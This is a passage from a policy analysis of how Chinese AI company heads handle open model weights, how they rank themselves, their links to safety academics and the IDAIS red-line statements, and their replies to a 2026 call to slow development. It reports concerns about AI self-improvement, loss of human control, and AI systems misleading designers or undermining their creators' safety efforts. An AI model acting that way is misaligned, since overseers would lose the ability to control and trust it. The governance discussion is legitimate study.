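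In March 2025, when Chinese companies were opening models every few weeks, Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that open releases let these companies draw on developers worldwide without paying all the costs of improvement. She also warned that foreign companies could refine the models and outcompete their makers, so Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent might eventually restrict access to protect their intellectual property and earn revenue. Alibaba released its closed Qwen3-Max six months later, and Baidu released Ernie 5.0 two months after that. Because Yoon made her forecast before the closures, it is better evidence for the business explanation than any account written afterwards.

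### How Chinese developers rated themselves in January 2026

Whether a Chinese company counts as a leader depends partly on whom it compares itself with. At AGI-Next, Tang Jie and engineers from Alibaba and Tencent said they were behind the Americans.

Tang spoke two days after Zhipu's shares began trading. He said some people were excited by China's open releases and thought its models had overtaken America's, but "our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed and so are left out of comparisons among open models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says Chinese developers were "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good". Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) gives a milder version of his remark about the gap, saying it may not have narrowed.

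In his letter to staff that same week, Tang had presented openness as a principle. He could believe in publishing models and still doubt that they are the world's best. But his remark at the summit weakens any claim that openness has let China catch up.

The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in three to five years. Lin called this "a dangerous question", because nobody is supposed to discourage the audience, and then answered 20%, which he considered very optimistic. He estimated the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and others used a great deal of theirs for research on the next generation of models, while his team needed most of its own just to meet delivery commitments.

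Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability was quite high. He said Chinese teams copy a proven method quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. They would need better chipmaking equipment, more customers willing to pay, and more people ready to try unproven ideas. But when he had to name the company most likely to find the next big method, he chose OpenAI.

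Yao also gave a reason why trailing companies need a different way to compete. He imagined an American employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The best model completes eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six. Nobody knows in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so someone has to check them all. Many businesses will therefore pay $200 a month for the best model even when a slightly worse one costs $50 or $20. If Yao is right, a company in second or third place can't compete by charging slightly less than the leader. It has to be much cheaper or offer something the leader won't, such as the model's weights.

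He added that many teams look for customers abroad because Chinese businesses are reluctant to pay for software. These start-ups compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and their rank within China matters less.

The speakers had some reason to sound modest, because an industry that says it is behind has a stronger case for help. Tang wanted the government to improve conditions for innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power. But a founder whose company's shares have been trading for two days has little to gain from telling the public that the gap with his competitors may be growing, which makes the remark more credible than a boast would have been.

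Lin also raised a danger of future models that decide for themselves what to do, in a passage that ChinaTalk's shortened translation leaves out. According to Geopolitechs, he worried more about a model doing something wrong, such as throwing a bomb into a conference hall, than about it saying something wrong. He compared the problem to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. Alibaba hopes to sell agents of this kind, so he had a commercial reason to avoid the subject. He still called self-directed learning an essential next step. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took the opposite tone at the summit. He said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

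### Where the rule fails

Zhipu broke Shum's rule, at least by its rank in China, when it published GLM-4.5 for everyone to use. Tang told AGI-Next that Zhipu, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi take turns in the lead, and that on 28 July 2025, the day the model came out, "we were in front". The exception is smaller because a lead that may last only a few weeks is worth less than the one Baidu had in 2024. Tang also had a commercial reason to publish. Zhipu and about a dozen competitors had released chatbots in 2023, and none drew the users they expected. After DeepSeek's success, Zhipu bet on programming instead, where its customers are developers, who like to try a model before they pay for it.

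DeepSeek is a clearer exception. In July 2024, when Liang Wenfeng promised to keep its models open, the company was small and little known abroad, so the promise fitted the rule. Six months later it was the Chinese developer that others had to respond to. Baidu and Alibaba both kept flagship models closed in the following year, but DeepSeek has published every model since. Its low prices make this affordable, as Liang explained to investors, although he had made the promise two years before he gave them that argument. Yao, who works for a competitor, said at AGI-Next that DeepSeek cares less about rankings than about what is the right thing to do. He was praising its research, but a company that cares little about its rank is also less likely to change its policy when its rank changes.

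The table applies a strict version of the rule, in which leaders close their models and everyone else opens them.

| Company and model | Position in China at the time | Weights | Fits by rank in China? | Fits by rank in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie (2024) | Leading | Closed | Yes | No |
| Baidu, Ernie 4.5 (2025) | Behind Qwen and DeepSeek among developers | Open | Yes | Yes |
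| Baidu, Ernie 5.0 (2026) | First on LMArena | Closed | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Among the leaders | Closed | Yes | No |
| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 (2025) | Briefly first, by Tang's account | Open | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 and later | Among the leaders | Open | No | Yes |
| MiniMax, M2 (2025) | No clear rank | Open | Unclear | Yes |
| 01.AI, Yi-Lightning | No clear rank | Closed | Unclear | No |

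Neither ranking works for all the companies. Baidu and Alibaba behave like companies protecting their position in China, where they already have many customers, while Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax behave like companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Yao's remark about foreign customers makes this division plausible, but the explanation was fitted to the results, and anyone who can choose the ranking after seeing the results can make the rule fit almost any company.

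Yan Junjie's MiniMax is a weak test of the rule. It also earns money from companion and video apps, so it loses less money by giving away a language model than a company that sells nothing else would. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI switched from an open model to a closed one, which would fit the rule if the company had risen in the rankings between the two, but gaining paying customers would explain the switch just as well.

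A better test would come if a Chinese start-up caught up with the Americans. By Shum's rule, Liang and Tang should then find reasons to close their best models. Liang hopes to narrow DeepSeek's gap with the Americans, and Yan has promised to publish weights until AGI arrives, so both may have to choose whether to keep their best models open. If they kept publishing after their models became the best in the world, the explanation would have to be either another business reason, such as Liang's argument about prices, or conviction.

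Business interest is an even weaker explanation for Zhang Peng's signature on the call to ban superintelligence. Signing brought Zhipu no obvious customers, though it may have improved the company's reputation with foreign researchers.

### What they tell investors

Within a week, Li discussed open models both in a conference speech and to shareholders on Baidu's earnings call of 18 February 2025, so the two statements can be compared. Baidu's shares trade in New York, where shareholders can sue a company if its executives mislead them about important facts.

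Li gave the same main reason on both occasions. "One thing we learned from DeepSeek is that open-sourcing can greatly help adoption," he said on the call, according to *China's Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move* (Sriram and Mo). *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer* (Li Dan, 2025) reports that he again spoke of people trying an open model out of curiosity, and said that any model, open or closed, becomes valuable only when it solves real problems on a large scale. He is more likely to have meant it because he gave the same reason to two such different audiences.

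Li added on the call that the decision rested on "deep confidence in our technology leadership". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his explanation, because a company that leads has less need to copy a competitor's way of winning users. The claim also reverses his 2024 argument that the strongest models would stay closed. It was a safe claim to make, since a shareholder would find it very hard to prove that he lacked confidence.

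Baidu's revenue for the quarter fell by 2% to 34.12 billion yuan. Online marketing revenue, excluding the video service iQIYI, fell by 7% to 17.9 billion, while cloud revenue rose by 26% to 7.1 billion. Ernie was handling 1.65 billion requests a day in December, up from 600 million in August, so business use was growing fast when Baidu opened the model. Ernie lacked popularity with the public and with developers, and making it free could help with both. Investors were not immediately persuaded, and Baidu's American shares fell by about 7% in early trading.

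For Tang and Yan, the closest equivalents are the prospectuses that Zhipu and MiniMax filed in Hong Kong before listing in January 2026. If openness is mainly a way to find customers, the companies should describe there how free downloads lead to paid use, and warn investors that competitors may run the same models for less. If a founder calls openness a principle on stage but his company's prospectus treats it as marketing, there would be more reason to doubt a promise from him never to close a model.

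## Where company heads agree and disagree with Chinese safety academics

Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu have both signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on how to prevent an AI catastrophe. No leader of the other five companies is listed as a signatory for the first four meetings. The academics behind these statements want governments to register powerful models and to be able to stop dangerous ones from spreading. The company heads have not asked for such limits in their recorded speeches and memos. The two groups agree more about open models, which several of the academics defend.

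### Six academics

Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2024, he described advanced AI as a new species many times more powerful than people. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Yao was more hopeful at the same conference a year later. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports him saying that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if safety governance worked well. The two speeches don't conflict, because his 2024 warning was about what would happen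 if people did nothing.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. In the long term, he said, "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, includes the quotation in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

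Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now a professor at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023. He said that, given the choice, humanity might have done better never to discover uranium and radium. Yao and Xue Lan, who leads a Tsinghua institute on the international governance of AI, helped write an article in *Science* in May 2024 that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

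In July 2024, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a diagonal line on a graph of the two. Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) said on the March 2024 panel in Beijing that he feared human extinction and wanted safety certification.

These six people recommend different things. Zeng signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zhou's laboratory trains models, and he wants safety research to keep up with those models. Taken literally, his law would also require a developer to wait whenever safety fell behind, but he has presented it as a guide to building AI. Zeng also thinks part of the solution depends on how people behave. He has argued that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and that people who treat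 other forms of life badly can't expect kindness from it.

The academic Zhang Hongjiang recommended two different levels of safety spending in March 2024. He signed an IDAIS statement that AI developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, but on the panel that month he suggested only 10% or 15%. He may have thought companies would accept no more than that.

### How common these views are

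In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from both countries about extreme AI risks. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能), which led them to other terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They prioritized government officials and people at leading academic institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. The American search was similar and focused on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

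They found experts in both countries who feared that AI systems could escape human control or rapidly improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". Computer scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. The Chinese material also contained much more about political content, including a standard that tells companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information.

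None of the Chinese quotations comes from the head of an AI company, while the American ones include Senate testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The search method alone could explain this difference, because it favoured officials and academics in China but testimony in the United States, where senators sometimes question chief executives.

The study also cannot show how common concern about extreme risk is in either country, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely they are. They describe their choice of statements as subjective and illustrative. They refer to the Chinese scholars who fear an existential catastrophe as an influential minority, but do not estimate how many company heads are worried about extreme risk.

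### What the scientists asked for

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from companies that develop AI.

The Oxford statement called for independent audits of frontier developers. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes the statement's recommendation that crossing some red lines should trigger the immediate termination of an AI system, "including all copies". The developer of an open model could not comply once people had downloaded the model.

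The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
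- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Developers would have to prove, through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. By signing, Zhang Peng endorsed a system in which Zhipu's foreign sales could depend on whether China's AI rules met that standard.

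In Venice that September, the scientists proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. They also called for developers to give stronger safety guarantees for advanced systems, and for research into how to verify safety claims made by companies and states. In Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed deception by AI systems, declaring that some systems already "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had mostly described such dangers as future risks.

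The most recent statement, from a meeting in London, deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists expected people with minimal technical skill to gain, within a year, some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. They thought the biological danger would follow soon after.

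### Who signed from the companies

| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories from Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Audits and shutdown | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (AsiaInfo) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees and verification | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |
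| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Not established |

The Shanghai entry relies on an unofficial copy of IDAIS's web page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) independently confirms that Zhu, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, but his name is not on the copied list. Tian Tian has a commercial interest in the subject because RealAI sells products that make AI more secure.

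Zhang and ByteDance's Li Hang had not expressed major concerns about frontier risks before they signed the statement in Beijing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Concordia AI also pointed out that the statement contains no binding requirements, so neither company had committed to any particular safety measure.

It is unclear whether Zhang has since repeated the red lines on Zhipu's behalf. The company came closest to doing so in May 2024, when it joined the Seoul commitments. Those let Zhipu choose its own thresholds, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted common ones. Zhang went further in October 2025 by signing the letter against superintelligence, but the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu's corporate communications did not discuss extreme risks.

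Tang's signature in Venice is firmer evidence of his views than the institute's undated paraphrase. The statement he signed, which Noema printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says humanity is moving closer to a world where AI matches and surpasses human intelligence, and warns of the loss of human control. IDAIS lists Tang first as chief scientist of Zhipu and then as a Tsinghua professor. He is the clearest case of someone in both groups. As a professor he would benefit from more money for safety research, but as Zhipu's founder he would have to find some of that money and accept any delay to his models.

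Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI is not among the signatories, but he was one of the chief executives who met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The scientists presented their red lines and discussed existential risk. The announcement reports enthusiasm from officials but does not give Lee's response. So he had at least heard the argument for red lines almost a year before 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments.

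### How the academics reach companies and officials

The academics' most formal channel is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT. Singer and colleagues found that its main purpose was to represent China abroad. They could identify no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Unlike the British and American safety institutes, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did.

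A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris repeats one of the scientists' ideas. Its Chinese text calls for the international community to have the means to curb the "distribution and operation of dangerous models" (危险模型分发和运营), almost the same words the Beijing statement had used eleven months earlier. The document also calls for red lines and for early warning of AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

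The companies' commitments are weaker than that language. On 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended, CnAISDA hosted the WAIC session where the revised commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) were released. Wei Kai of CAICT, who chairs the alliance's general working group, is on the copied IDAIS list, so a leading figure in the alliance had just endorsed global red lines. But the revised commitments contain no such red lines, and Concordia AI found the public summaries of how companies were carrying out the commitments fairly generic.

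The Shanghai AI Laboratory can influence companies in a more practical way because it tests their products. For the technical report that accompanied its risk framework, the lab checked 18 leading models for signs of dangerous abilities. Zhou's 45-degree law has also reached the government. At the CnAISDA session, an official from the state planning agency praised it as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

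BAAI co-hosted the Beijing dialogue. At its own annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute, eight months before CnAISDA appeared. Officials also value BAAI for reasons other than safety. When Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI and Baidu on 13 March 2024, two days after the dialogue ended, he discussed AI's importance for economic development, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*.

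At WAIC, the academics can address company staff and officials together. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than one hundred smaller forums there in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and Zeng took part in Concordia AI's own forum in 2024. In 2026, Zhou and Xue joined Bengio at another forum to discuss open weights and AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI. Executives can easily skip these sessions, but the IDAIS scientists also met privately after their Shanghai dialogue with senior executives, whom IDAIS does not name.

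Officials have adopted some of the academics' vocabulary. According to MIRI, the national cybersecurity standards committee wrote in September 2026 that AI showed a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement. But officials may understand control differently from the academics. In the DigiChina forum on Xi Jinping's WAIC speech, Rebecca Arcesati cited an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal that extends human control to include people keeping their own judgement and power. She doubted that Chinese leaders were clearly worried about alignment in the scientists' sense. Singer and colleagues similarly thought the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

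### Four points of comparison

| Question | Safety academics | Company heads |
|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a real prospect? | Yes | Zhang Peng and Tang signed statements that treat it as one; Wu and Liang describe self-improving AI without mentioning it |
| Should limits bind developers? | IDAIS wants registration, audits and red lines | Zhang Peng endorsed red lines and a ban on superintelligence; no proposal from Liang, Yan or Wu |
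| Should companies ever withhold weights? | IDAIS wants to stop dangerous models from spreading; Xue favours open source | Tang and Liang favour openness and state no limit |
| Should laboratories coordinate across borders? | Yes, with support from governments | Zhang Peng and Tang signed joint statements; no known offer to a named Western laboratory |

On loss of control, the academics and the company heads partly agree about how AI will develop but draw opposite conclusions. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, said at WAIC that July that AI would develop faster once it was in charge of its own training. Liang Wenfeng says he expects the same in the leaked transcript. Zheng concluded that AI could then "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", while Liang sees the acceleration as the reason to pursue self-improvement.

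The first red line might allow these plans, because it permits self-improvement with human approval and assistance. Tang's plan for models that train themselves could comply if Zhipu's staff approved each new version and helped make it. Liang's plan could also comply, but he expects the models to need less and less help, and he does not say who would decide whether they may build a successor. The academics would want an answer before DeepSeek's models reached that stage.

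The disagreement is clearest on binding limits. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, and Zhang Hongjiang's certification would have the same effect. Under such a rule, Zhipu would have had to show that GLM-5.3, a model skilled at exploiting security flaws, could not carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own. Instead, Zhipu decided for itself to delay publishing the weights by two weeks. Tang's memo calls for "extreme safety governance", but it would leave that governance to Zhipu. However, the academics do not always insist on binding rules, and CnAISDA has so far promoted voluntary commitments.

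Some of the academics' allies have defended open weights with Tang's argument. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads a Tsinghua centre on international security, wrote in February 2025 that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. Singer and colleagues describe this as a direct challenge to Bengio, who has warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu and Bengio had both signed the Beijing statement, calling for broad access to AI's benefits and limits on the spread of the most dangerous technologies. These aims are compatible if people agree on which models are too dangerous to publish, but the statement contains no threshold for that, and neither Tang nor Liang sets one.

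The academics have gone furthest beyond the company heads in coordinating across borders. They have met Western scientists five times and agreed on a statement each time. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, and Tang, the founder of Zhipu, both signed the Venice statement, which included proposals for verifying safety claims. They signed as participants in a scientific meeting and did not commit their companies to joint testing, and two years later Anthropic accused Zhipu of copying Claude.

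Since July 2025, the AIIA commitments, which apply to all six companies, have also included a clause on international exchange. According to Concordia AI, signatories promise to take part in global dialogues and share good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Liang or Yan could cite this clause when proposing safety work with an American laboratory. Such a proposal would still face political obstacles, since the United States has put BAAI on its trade blacklist and American officials worry that technical cooperation could improve China's dangerous capabilities.

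### How much the academics explain

Academics may have influenced Zhipu's leaders. Zhang had not voiced serious concern about frontier risks before he joined the scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments that May, and the next year Zhang backed a ban on superintelligence. The company also has unusually close links with Tsinghua, where Tang, Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin all work.

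But the same links may explain why the organisers invited Zhang. He may already have been worried and had no earlier occasion to say so. Signing beside famous scientists could also improve the reputation of a young company that was trying to become known abroad. Separating these motives would require knowing what Zhang thought before the invitation, or finding a decision that Zhipu changed because the academics objected. Zhipu's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is a possible example, but the reported reason was the model's skill at hacking, and no report connects the delay with the academics.

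Personal ties also do not guarantee influence. Zhang Ya-Qin was once president of Baidu, but Robin Li's reported arguments, both for closing models and for opening them, are about cost, revenue and adoption. Liang and Eddie Wu could have heard the academics' warnings at WAIC or read them in the Chinese press, but their recorded remarks do not mention red lines.

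## Responses to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. Chinese officials and state newspapers answered within two days, and several prominent academics responded at a forum in Hong Kong that December. No direct reply is known from the head of any of the six companies. Officials, companies and academics all faced the same proposal, so comparing their responses helps test whether state policy, business interest or academic influence best explains what company heads say.

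### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wrote on his personal website that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, he feared that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would give researchers time to make them much safer. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and checks on progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

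*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted stronger action against chip smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and distillation. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) adds that he thought a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and believed the United States and other countries should try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

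Amodei was therefore asking Chinese founders to accept a safety measure while also wanting their companies to have fewer chips. Even a founder who feared loss of control as much as he does could have rejected the proposal.

### Officials and state media

On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an AP report in The New Indian Express, also describes his answer as a reply to the request to curb China. *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, instead presents it as criticism of the calls for a slowdown.

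Guo sounded different the next day, when he called for safeguards against loss of control. He had been asked about the dangers of AI in general, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), and he added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. The ministry objected to holding China back, but in these two answers it did not say whether AI development should slow down.

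Stan also quotes the commerce ministry calling the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Bloomberg's report quotes only the Foreign Ministry, so that attribution needs confirmation.

An editorial in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called the proposal "self-serving" and compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also supported the planned talks on AI safety between the Chinese and US governments, arguing that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone".

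The national standards committee released its new AI safety framework on the day of the editorial. The committee warned of recursive self-improvement, the main danger in Amodei's essay, and said that the technology's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control". It can hardly have written this in reply to the essay, which was published only two days earlier. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Premier Li Qiang had already warned in June of "losing control of technology". DonanımHaber's *Çin’den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt* reports that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article the day after Amodei's essay, calling for faster work on systems to prevent and control AI risks.

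Officials therefore share some of Amodei's worry but have not adopted his remedy. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, a South Korean commentary, argues that American companies decide for themselves whether to slow down, while Chinese companies accelerate and leave it to the state to restrain them. In its view, Chinese regulators want to prevent one accident from stopping the whole industry, not to cap the industry's speed. If company heads see their role in the same way, they might regard a slowdown as a question for officials. But the framework is not binding, so for now state control is weaker than this arrangement would require.

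### The charge of self-interest

Global Times argued against the proposal and interviewed several Chinese analysts. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". He noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public and could present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and safety tests would cost smaller competitors more than the leaders, which can easily afford them.

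Liu Dian's argument is more useful because it is true of many safety rules, whatever the motives behind them. Regulators could reduce the problem by applying the strictest tests only to the most capable models. Anthropic's interest in a slowdown doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, especially when a Chinese standards committee describes the same one.

Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes a prediction that telecoms analyst Ma Jihua made to Global Times: "No company will actually slow down." By December, Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said that doing so had hurt his company competitively. These statements are some evidence against Ma's prediction, though they come from the companies themselves.

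TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* reports that a separate Global Times commentary argued that excluding China from AI innovation would markedly increase the risk of losing control. Amodei faces a related problem, and told CBS News that the hardest dilemma in his plan was that China and other adversaries might not slow down.

### What the company heads did

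Searches by name up to early December 2026 found no reply to Amodei from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Robin Li of Baidu or Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. No reply is known from Joe Tsai or Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Zhang Peng or Tang Jie of Zhipu, or Yan Junjie of MiniMax. The evidence that these five did not reply is weaker, and one of them may well have commented in Chinese without attracting attention abroad.

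Tang came closest to addressing the subject. On 17 September, five days after the essay, he wrote that a basic loop of self-improvement was already running at Zhipu, the financial outlet Yicai reported in *智谱创始人唐杰* (第一财经, 2026). Zhipu had moved its model GLM-5.3-Flash onto Chinese AI chips within two weeks and made it process 3.2 times as much work in the same time. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the job.

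Tang thought the real breakthrough was the set of checks his team had built, which tell the agent whether each part of its work has succeeded. With automatic checks, every task an agent completes could also help train the next model, which can try the task many times and learn from the results. Tang wrote that full recursive self-improvement was still far off. Yicai's short report doesn't mention Amodei or any danger.

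Tang was also discussing danger by 2 November, when Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that he considered recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that could transform research but create new risks for human oversight. Of the known remarks by company heads after Amodei's essay, this is the closest to Amodei's concern, although Tang still presented self-improvement as the way forward.

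The OhmyNews commentary also attributes to Tang, without a date or an original source, the remark that if a model has not reached true AGI, the safety under discussion may still be a low-level problem. It presents this as the opposite of Amodei's position. If Tang did say it, he may have meant that today's safety debates are premature, or that the serious dangers will come with AGI. The second meaning would fit his July memo, which called for "extreme safety governance".

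Zhipu is investing in the technology that worries Amodei. The company said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising on new GLM models and a "fully self-learning system", according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It seems to have announced this on 13 September, the day after the essay. On 14 September, Yicai reported sharp falls in the shares of Hong Kong's two listed model developers and attributed them in its headline to new fundraising and signals of a slowdown abroad. Tang and Yan therefore had to consider nervous shareholders if they wanted to comment.

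Tsai spoke to founders and investors in Turin on 7 October. Constantin (2026), in *Joe Tsai*, quotes him as saying that open source is "the only way to go" for Europe's independence in AI. The interviewer asked whether limits such as American chip controls had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Tsai agreed, saying "If you are scraping all along, that drives you". He addressed chip controls, which are one half of Amodei's proposal, but is not reported to have mentioned the other half.

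JawaPos' fuller account, *Joe Tsai Dorong Eropa Pakai AI Open Source* (2026), reports that Tsai also said Chinese companies publish many of their model designs and methods for running models efficiently, while American developers of closed models publish less and less research. He warned that no country should depend wholly on another's technology, because a change of government could cut off access. Alibaba Cloud had opened a data centre in France in June, so European companies that followed his advice might become its customers.

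Robin Li had a better opportunity to discuss risk when he joined a panel of business leaders in Shenzhen on 17 November, two days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to hold talks there that would probably cover the dangers of AI. When asked about the state of AI in the world, he called it "urgent". CNA's *Head of China's Baidu warns of AI 'bubble' ahead of APEC talks* reports that he was concerned that most companies had not earned more by adopting AI, and that fears of a bubble could come true unless that changed. He wanted companies to find uses that raise revenue and to reorganise their work around AI, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks*. Baidu had announced a sixth consecutive fall in quarterly revenue the day before the panel, which probably explains his choice of subject better than any view about catastrophe.

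### DeepSeek's engineer and the 16 models

The only known reply from inside one of the six companies came from the DeepSeek engineer, who told Nikkei Asia he doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would keep AI open and affordable. His doubt is about who would control AI if development slowed, and he could still think the technology is dangerous.

Nikkei Asia also counted 16 models that Chinese developers released in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. NDTV Profit, which relays the count, sees it as a sign that Chinese companies have little interest in slowing down. But developers spend months preparing a model, so they had planned most of these releases before Amodei wrote his essay. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, two days before the essay. Without figures for earlier months, the count also cannot show whether Chinese companies sped up. Fewer releases over the following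 six months would be better evidence of a response.

In *China is scared of AI*, Chan writes that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and believe that a runaway acceleration is a long way off, so they see no reason to slow down now. Tang's September post supports this explanation, which involves neither politics nor profit. Chan also says that the founders of Chinese AI companies don't warn about superhuman AI as Altman once did. That is broadly right, but the statements Tang and Zhang Peng have signed are exceptions.

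### The academics in Hong Kong

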